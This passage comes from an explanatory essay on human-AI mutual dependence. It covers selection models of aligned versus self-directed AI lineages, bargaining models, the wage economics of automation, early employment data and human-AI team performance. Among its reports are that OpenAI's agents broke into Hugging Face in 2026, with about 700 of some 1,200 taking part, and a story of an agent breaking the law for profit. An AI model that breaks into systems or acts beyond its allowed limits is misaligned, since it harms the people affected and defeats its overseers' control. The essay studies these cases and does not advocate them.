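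People may also stop targeting their help. Someone has to find out which systems actually help people, and everyone benefits from that work whether or not they contribute. Lo and Zhao model two types of people, those who check and those who help indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally from alignment, the checkers gradually die out because checking takes extra effort. If checkers receive enough private benefit, checking can survive, but only once enough people do it. In the example, if checkers are 90% accurate and everyone else helps at random, about 89% of people have to be checkers before selection favours any alignment.

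Treating checking as an inherited trait is a stretch, because people can change their habits within a year and governments can pay for inspectors out of taxes. But checking still has a free-rider problem, since a company that audits its AI suppliers carefully bears the full cost while its competitors also benefit from the better systems. People might also lose the ability to check as they come to rely on AI, which would be a form of gradual disempowerment.

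Restrictions can also produce alignment. While people refuse to deploy or fund systems they judge to be self-directed, aligned systems become more common even without other rewards. Once the restrictions end, self-directed systems gain ground again unless people reward alignment in some other way. If people judged poorly, many of the systems that spread under the restrictions may only have looked aligned.

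### When some alignment is too little

The share of aligned instances that is best for a machine lineage may be too small for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population has its own growth rate, which aligned instances raise and self-directed instances lower. These effects get stronger as machines become more numerous relative to people. If an aligned instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and there is no limit to how strong the effects can become, at least half the instances must be aligned for people to survive in the long run. If only 7.75% are aligned, each aligned instance would have to do about twelve times as much good as each self-directed one does harm.

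In this model, machines' dependence on people gives people some protection even when it produces little alignment. Too little alignment can wipe people out only if machines can outgrow them without human help. Machines that depend entirely on human rescue cannot drive the human population to zero, because as people decline, they can restore fewer machines. Each shock then cuts the machine population more deeply, and the harm to people shrinks. In one simulation, both populations fell and then recovered.

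When machines can grow without people, chance may decide whether people do well or dwindle. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same illustrative numbers, varying only the timing of shocks. In 52% of them, alignment rose within ten human generations to a level at which people kept growing. They show one run in which people did well after five shocks in the first human generation, and another in which people dwindled after only one. In the first run, the early shocks held back the AI population and gave people time to build up their capacity to restore machines, which made alignment more valuable.

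### How much the assumptions matter

The insurance in the model works because a lineage has both aligned and self-directed instances. Lo and Zhao assume that each instance behaves independently of the others, like separate tosses of a weighted coin. But copies of one AI model have the same weights and probably tend to behave alike. Lo and Zhao note that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part. The agents did not all behave the same way, but the 700 that joined the break-in hardly acted independently.

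Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage act together. Selection then favours either full alignment or none, and people have to meet a higher standard to get any. With the example's numbers, selection favours none, so even the 7.75% disappears. Full alignment would do better only if shocks came in more than about 4.6% of generations, over twice as often as in the example. At a targeting accuracy of 99.5%, however, selection would favour full alignment, whereas independent instances would have an aligned share of only about 20%.

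The parameters are also uncertain. Nobody has a record of failures that wipe out every AI instance people do not restore, so there is no good estimate of p. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose themselves, assuming no rewards or self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and enough for human survival in 2.4%. The latter figure rose to 99.7% when they made shocks more frequent, targeting more accurate, alignment less of a disadvantage and the required share lower. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, and Lo and Zhao do not present them as probabilities of survival.

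Adding rewards worth 20% of normal yield raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. This may be the more useful result, because AI systems today are funded mainly by what customers and investors pay in normal times, not by rescue after disasters. Whether the payments encourage alignment depends on what people pay for. A patient who pays for a correct diagnosis rewards a system for helping, but a company that pays for an agent's profits without asking how it made them may reward an agent that breaks the law, like the one in Hendrycks's story.

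Selection in the model can also be slow. In simulations of the period after restrictions end, the aligned share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its final level. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 human generations, during which developers would redesign their systems many times. Hendrycks expects that several AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes, which would shorten the process to days. Until then, developers' decisions probably matter much more than the selection the model describes.

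The model's weakest part is its treatment of the human population. Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects human numbers instead of deriving it from wages, production or competition for land and energy. In particular, they assume that self-directed instances harm people. If those instances left people alone, people would survive without any alignment. The model can therefore show that selection may fail to prevent a conflict over resources, but Lo and Zhao assume that the conflict exists. They also measure human welfare by population size, although birth rates have fallen in many countries as people became richer.

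### Other models of mutual dependence

According to Lo and Zhao, Farmer and Belin wrote in 1991 that early artificial life-forms lived in symbiosis with people, whom they needed in order to reproduce and evolve. Farmer and Belin thought that self-modifying, autonomous systems could replace this partnership, and they urged people to shape the evolution of such systems early. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that people would need to act even earlier, because in their example the incentive to help people disappears when machines have 6.3% of the human restoration capacity, long before they can manage without people.

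Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about what institutions can do and calls the goal "conditional mutualism under governance". People supply AI systems with energy, data and maintenance, and AI systems supply information, prediction and physical help. In the formal model, society moves in whatever direction most improves a single score, which rises with safety, usefulness to both sides, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict. Chakraborty proves that society in this model settles into one stable state if governance and other restraining forces outweigh the two sides' tendency to reinforce each other's growth.

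Chakraborty's proof shows less than it may seem to, because the model counts any stable state as coexistence, even one in which people do badly. The proof also assumes reciprocity from the start, since everything in the model moves towards a higher common score and no AI system can gain by exploiting people. Lo and Zhao's model allows a lineage to spread by neglecting people, so it can be used to test whether reciprocity would survive.

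Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler set of equations and allow bad outcomes. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for either side. The proof does not cover these simulations because they have more than one possible outcome. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and low or moderate levels usually led to coexistence. On an index of coexistence, the standard case scored 0.991, the case without governance 0.320 and the case with too much governance 0.352. Heavy governance prevented domination but also suppressed useful AI development. The percentages depend on the chosen equations and starting points, so they are weak evidence about the real odds, but the model shows how both too little and too much governance could fail.

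Mohseni reaches a stricter conclusion by modelling a bargain over resources. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If machines would lose 40% of their output without human cooperation, they are better off giving people 30%, even if they don't care about people. If they would lose only 20%, they will not give people 30% unless people can also threaten damage worth more than another 10%. As machines produce more, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of their output. Even when machines would gain from giving people 30%, they may give less, because machines with enough bargaining power will give people just enough to keep them working.

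Horses, one of Butler's examples of well-treated animals, show what can happen when the stronger partner no longer needs the weaker one. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But horses, like gorillas, had nothing to bargain with.

Machines may need human electricians without needing any particular one, which limits what each electrician can bargain for. If a million electricians can do the job and compete for it, Mohseni's model predicts that each will get only what he would have had without a deal. The gains go to people who control something machines cannot get elsewhere, or to groups that bargain together.

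## Human work beside machines that can do every task

Once machines can do the wiring, an electrician's earnings depend on how cheaply they do it and on what else people will pay him for. Economists study this by dividing jobs into tasks, because a machine seldom takes over everything a worker does at once.

Suppose an insurer needs eight workers for every thousand claims, each doing a different task. Software takes over two of the tasks, so a thousand claims now need only six workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the displacement effect. But each claim also costs less to process, so the insurer can lower its prices and sell more policies. If claims grow by half, the insurer needs nine workers, one more than before. If they grow by only a tenth, it needs between six and seven. The gain from lower costs is the productivity effect. As NBER's *New Insights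 on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* explains, demand for workers rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

The insurer may also find new work for people, such as investigating suspicious claims the software flags. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Two new tasks would bring the insurer back to eight workers per thousand claims. Automation always lowers labour's share of output, even when it creates jobs, and new tasks always raise that share. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

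New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, reports that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that new occupations recombine old mental operations. The new task of writing chatbot prompts, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the answer and judging it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek and Suh define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, could do any new job as soon as somebody invented it. New tasks therefore protect workers only while some operations remain too difficult or too expensive for machines.

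### The Turing Trap

In "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson thinks engineers put too much effort into imitating people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. If a machine lets workers do something new, its owner still needs them, and they can insist on a share of the gains. If it does what they already do, the owner can manage without them. The owner might still share the gains, but the workers could no longer insist on it, and they may lose political influence as well.

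Much of this bargaining power comes from knowledge. A nurse who leaves a hospital takes what she knows with her, and the hospital cannot sell it or give it to someone else. Once a program contains the same knowledge, its owner can do both.

According to Brynjolfsson, researchers are drawn to building machines that imitate humans because a human ability proves that the task is possible. Managers are drawn to them because replacing a worker with a machine is simpler than redesigning the business, and because wages are usually their largest cost. To show the limits of this approach, he imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free clay pots, but their living standards and health would have been far below today's, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and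 services. Brynjolfsson also notes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and takes this as a sign that technology has mostly made workers more valuable.

The thought experiment works because Daedalus automates herding and weaving but not invention. Machines that could also invent might have given the Greeks antibiotics, so imitating human work is a limited goal only if that work excludes research.

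It is also hard to say whether a given machine helps workers or replaces them. A program that lets one accountant do the work of three makes her more productive, but two of her colleagues may lose their jobs. Much depends on demand. In Brynjolfsson's own example, jet engines made each airline pilot far more productive, but people wanted so many more flights that the number of pilots grew.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

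Suppose machines become better than people at everything. A common reason for optimism is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they would give up less of other things to produce it than machines would. For example, a firm that needs reports written and checked can rent computing power by the hour or hire a person.

| | Reports per hour | Checks per hour | Reports given up for each check |
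|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or do 50 checks in an hour, and a person can write two reports or do five checks. The machine is 50 times as fast at reports but only ten times as fast at checks, so the person should do checks. Say the firm has ten hours of compute and one hour of the person's time, and needs 50 checks. If the person writes reports, the machine spends one hour on checks and nine on reports, and the firm gets 902 reports. If the person does five of the checks, the machine has 9.1 hours for reports, and the firm gets 910.

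Both sides can therefore gain from the trade. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. Even then, some exchange may be useful, because the AGI cannot spend the same time on two things.

But the person's five checks save only a tenth of an hour of compute. If compute costs $20 an hour, the firm will pay at most $2 for an hour of the person's time, because the machine can do the same checks for that. If compute falls to $2 an hour, the most the firm will pay falls to 20 cents. A program that did both jobs ten times as fast would have the same effect.

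The wage may also be below the ceiling. If there are more workers than checks to do, some of them have to write reports. When compute costs $20, an hour of that work is worth only 40 cents, and competition pulls everyone's wage down towards that. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that pays for food.

Two things could raise the wage. If compute stayed so scarce that firms bid it up to $300 an hour, the person could earn up to $30. Or the buyer might insist on a human checker, in which case the price of compute would not limit the wage.

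A wage of 20 cents is also not necessarily low. If machines made everything a hundred times cheaper, it would buy what $20 buys now. But food and housing need land and energy, which data centres also need, so the prices that matter most to a poor worker may fall least.

### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh model the period before machines can do everything. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computation. Capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers together, can do any task that has become automatable, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a lack of another.

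At first automation raises wages, because output grows as capital takes over tasks that were short of workers. Each newly automated task also pushes workers into the tasks that remain. Eventually those tasks have so many workers that an extra one would be just as useful in a task machines can do. From then on, labour has no scarcity value and earns the same as capital.

This can happen well before machines can do everything. If the economy has as much capital as labour, in the model's units, it happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with ten times as much capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages start to fall when machines can do around 83% of tasks, and they drop by about 85%.

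Investment pushes wages up, because more capital makes workers scarcer relative to capital. How wages change over time therefore depends on the relative speed of automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Growth of about 2% a year |
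| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Slight growth, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recovery from about year 9 |

With the values they chose, the wage collapses from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Meanwhile the economy grows by 18% a year. Labour's share of income starts at 66% and approaches zero after full automation, because capital keeps growing and the number of workers does not.

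If some tasks always remain for people, wages can rise forever, provided automation is slow enough. With the same values, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. Korinek and Suh write that labour's share of output approaches one between those two rates. This appears to be an error, because in their formulas wages grow more slowly than output in that range, which would push the share towards zero.

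The 5 and 20 years to AGI in the scenarios come from a guess that Hinton made in May 2023 and are not predictions. No one knows whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh think they do, because the brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. But society could also choose to keep some tasks for people, which would affect wages in the same way as if machines could not do them.

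Korinek and Suh's extensions to their model show how sensitive the outcome is to its assumptions. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity after 25, because the shortage of minerals holds back investment. Automated research has the opposite effect, and if it speeds up technological progress enough, wages rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model.

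A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the highest wage growth would start doing this after about 14 years. Wages would then keep rising, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

### When compute sets the wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where the economy ends up if some finite amount of compute can do any given kind of work and the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary if it can. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics may be supplementary.

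Restrepo explains why people cannot permanently specialise in some of the bottlenecks and leave the others to machines, as comparative advantage might suggest. The amount of work people do stays roughly fixed while the work machines do keeps growing, so any bottleneck left to people alone would hold back the whole economy. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to put compute into every bottleneck, even if people go on working there too.

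Once that happens, a worker earns the value of the compute he saves. In the example with reports and checks, he earns the $2 because he saves a tenth of an hour of compute at $20 an hour. People may still do all the supplementary work, but it pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate it. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

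Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. If machines needed as much computation as a brain, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, which would take a little over 16 years at one doubling a year. Until then, labour's share of income could stay above half. But the estimate for computers dates from early 2023 and is now too low, and a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

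Restrepo also argues that workers as a group will earn more after AGI than before. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what people used to produce. If their work were worth more there than in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges production as efficiently as possible, so this can't happen. Their wages in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as before.

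This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's model, in which workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay, but the two results assume different starting economies. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI contains only people. In Korinek and Suh's model, it also contains a lot of capital, and workers earn well before automation because they are scarce relative to that capital. After full automation each worker earns 0.5, the same amount he could have produced without capital. Workers who own no land or tools could move to the zone, but they would be poor there.

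Restrepo accepts that his proof does not hold for wages if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of both. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers can lose even if workers as a group gain.

Who loses during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though wages for particular skills fall temporarily. If compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate each task, machines can take over a task as soon as someone discovers how. A worker's wage then drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do.

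### Horses, human company and slow adoption

The horses that tractors replaced kept their comparative advantage, since there were still loads a horse could have pulled at some price, but that price no longer covered hay and a stable.

Unlike horses, people can learn other work, vote for a share of the output and own machines. An engineer with no job but a large pension fund may be better off after AGI than before it. The comparison with horses is therefore most accurate for people who have only their labour to sell, such as an engineer with no savings.

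Some human work might survive because people prefer that a human do it, just as many of the remaining horses are kept because people enjoy riding or racing them. Restrepo doubts that this preference will protect wages, because enough compute could make up for whatever a machine lacks. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman diagnostic system because it had no human touch. Few parents would, but they want a diagnosis for its result, and people value some other services because of who provides them. For example, spectators still follow the human chess championship, although chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years.

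If people kept spending a fixed share of their income on such services, wages would grow with the economy. For example, if the share is 5% and output grows twentyfold, spending on these services would equal the economy's entire previous output. Contrary to Restrepo's first assumption, no amount of compute could replace this work, so labour's share of income would not fall to zero. His result depends on how much people will pay for a human to do a job once a machine does it better, which nobody can measure yet.

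Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They mention two reasons why this protection might weaken. If machines became much fairer judges, it would be hard to justify leaving defendants to human error. If a robot priest were indistinguishable from a human one, people who preferred a human would find it hard to act on that preference. A law requiring providers to identify machines could help people tell the two kinds of priest apart, but it wouldn't address the argument for fairer judges.

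Tasks that machines cannot yet do also protect workers for now. In 2022 Brynjolfsson counted 26 tasks in a radiologist's job besides reading mammograms, including comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. If a machine did a third of a doctor's work, she could see at most 50% more patients, however fast the machine was. The rest of her work would become more valuable because it would limit how many patients she could see. But firms would gain most from automating a task that delays a whole hospital, so this protection lasts only as long as the task stays difficult to automate.

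In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because businesses have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Factories likewise took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because they first had to rearrange their machinery and change how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

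Restrepo's results concern the long run, so slow adoption does not refute them. But slow adoption matters a great deal to someone starting a career this year, and it can do more than postpone the problem. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives investment time to catch up. If some tasks always remain for people, wages can then grow steadily instead of collapsing.

### Young workers since 2022

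Current data can show how displacement compares with the other effects so far, but not what happens when machines do everything. The most detailed US evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compares their employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

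They find no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of exposed young workers is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay did not adjust in the same way.

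The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* compares the 19% with a gap of 13% a year earlier, but the 13% came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the simpler measure used for the 19%, the gap a year earlier was 15%.

To distinguish substitution from complementarity, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on whether people ask the language model Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. The employment declines are mainly in occupations where people use it to do the task. Where they use it mainly for help, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The rivalry account's claim about work thus fits some occupations and the complementarity account's claim fits others, even though the technology is the same.

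Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and some groups were already diverging before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same work, they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

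Remote work is another possible cause. Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home, and a firm may hesitate to hire beginners it can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they control for remote work. They add that remote work would not naturally explain why the declines are greatest where people use AI to automate tasks.

More recent data give a different impression. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use data for June to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. They chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it may be the first year in which workplaces used AI enough for any effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and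 it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate is nearly two percentage points higher when it includes those who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployment, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work in an occupation and to its exposure to AI. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, so it remains a possible explanation. Its effect is hard to separate from that of AI, though, because occupations exposed to AI often allow remote work too.

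The two studies can both be right. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but does not appear on a software firm's payroll. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also include young workers without degrees, and the household survey may be too small to detect a modest change among recent graduates. Together, the results suggest that young people are finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations but are not, so far, ending up without work in unusual numbers. The task model predicts this pattern if displacement is strong in some occupations while demand holds up elsewhere. The pattern is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption.

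The Indian Express quotes Brynjolfsson as worried about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". He and his colleagues also find that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring instead of from textbooks. Those workers gained much of this knowledge in junior jobs. If firms stop hiring juniors, the supply of experienced workers will shrink as the present ones retire. Their partnership with AI could then end even if machines never become able to do their work.

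## Whether people and machines together outperform machines alone

When an expert who works with AI retires, hiring a successor is worthwhile only if the successor adds something the AI lacks. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people to add goals, questions and judgement, based partly on a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to thinking. He spent about 85% of that time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. He also needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments on speech comparable before he could draw a conclusion in a few seconds. He noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

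If a computer did all the clerical work instantly, a person could do nearly seven times as much of the rest (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). Licklider did not make this calculation, and he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with very unlikely situations. Computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. They could also play a secondary role in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. Licklider called some large military and industrial systems "semi-automatic" rather than partnerships, because their operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

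Licklider also estimated how long the partnership might last. A study group working for the US Air Force had concluded that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. From this, Licklider reckoned on about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Licklider predicted that a person and a computer working together would do much better than a person alone. That was the natural comparison in 1960, when computers could do little research by themselves. Today the machine is often the stronger partner, so comparing the pair with a person alone is too easy a test.

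### Beating the better member

A human-machine team shows complementarity only if it outperforms its better member. The 2026 paper *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* recommends looking for a specific source of the advantage, such as information that only one member has. Even a team with such a source can lose more than it gains by working together.

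Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers, notices five of the ten errors and corrects four of them. But the person also wrongly overrides 5% of the 90 correct answers, which loses 4.5. The team scores 89.5%, slightly less than the machine alone. With the same four corrections, the team does worse than the machine whenever the person wrongly overrides more than about 4.4% of the correct answers.

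The next table keeps the person the same and changes only the machine.

| Machine alone | Team, if the person wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers | Rate of wrong overrides at which the team breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 84% | 10% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 99% | About 94.5% | 0.4% |

The person is just as careful in the last row as in the first, but a machine that is right 99% of the time leaves few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. In practice the rates would also change. The remaining errors might be harder to notice, and people who almost never find an error may stop looking.

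Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. With the 90% machine, the person corrects four errors and introduces 4.5, so the review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors would, on average, have done at least 12.5% more harm than the new ones. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. People may also have a right to make some decisions even when a machine would make them more accurately.

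### Human-computer chess teams

Chess gives an idea of how long a partnership can last after machines overtake people. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played in the first event of a new form of chess in which both players consulted computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that he had hoped for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

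"Freestyle" chess tournaments held from 2005 to 2008 allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the programs to examine positions deeply. In his view, weak players with a good process had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a worse process.

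Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that freestyle chess teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* found more mixed results when it used a stronger program from 2013 to compare the moves in 850 performances by freestyle entrants with those in 849 by computers from the same period. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as the stronger program, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. A team could also run several programs at once, so its results do not show how much the people contributed.

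By 2013 some observers found it hard to see any major advantage in human-computer teams. Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers. But that year a program won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team came third. One tournament isn't enough to date the change exactly, but any advantage seems to have disappeared within about 12 years of the amateurs' win and 20 years of Deep Blue's.

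The economist Tyler Cowen explains in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the human partner's main job had been to choose which program to follow when programs disagreed. Programs then became so strong that this no longer helped. The choice mattered again when strong programs with very different methods appeared, but by then another program was making it. Shoresh's simulations also suggest that combining different players can help. He paired a program trained to imitate human players with one that had learned by playing against itself, and found a high potential for the pair to do better than either alone. Software combined their moves, so a human style of play could be useful without a human taking part.

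*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) warns against treating this history as simply a success or a failure for collaboration, because computers replaced some of the players' skills and made others, such as managing several programs, more valuable.

In *Gwern about centaurs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avturchin (2018) relayed the essayist Gwern's harsher conclusion that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability. A commenter objected that chess, with its limited options and full information, is a poor guide to other human activities. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from it either. The objection weakens both predictions, because a chess program has complete information about the game, whereas a doctor may learn something from a patient that nobody has entered into the computer.

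### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Outside chess, many experiments have compared people, AI systems and human-AI teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g. This measure divides the difference between two groups' average performance by how much individual results vary, so that studies with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

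Teams of people and machines outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. How teams compared with the better partner varied with the task and with whether the person or the machine was stronger.

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
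| Creating open-ended content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a person's idea with routine details that a machine can fill in. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

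Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that show why it matters whether the person or the machine is better at a task. Participants used an AI system that was 73% accurate at two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Their explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

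The averages describe older technology and were already changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mainly evidence about that arrangement and much weaker evidence about other ways of sharing work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

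Overriding good advice is as much of a problem as accepting bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence that people discount correct advice from AI systems, and that AI assistance helps some readers and makes others worse in ways that are hard to predict. It concludes that where AI already makes better decisions than people, involving people has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

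### Newer systems and better designs

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could have made teamwork easier, since people can ask it questions and revise its work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) with a new collection of 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

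The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. The review also covers only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish and so often test older models. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but an example shows how dividing it could help. Suppose the machine from the earlier example, which gets 90 of 100 answers right, can flag its 20 least certain answers, and these include eight of its ten errors. If the person reviews only those 20, with the same skill as before, they correct 3.2 errors and spoil 0.6 of the 12 correct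 answers. The team then scores 92.6%, compared with 89.5% when the person reviews every answer, and the person does a fifth of the reviewing.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends similar choices for research teams. Teams should establish whether people or the AI are better at each task, and which has information the other lacks. They should also decide when to collect independent judgements before anyone sees the AI's answer, and when to settle a disagreement with a physical experiment.

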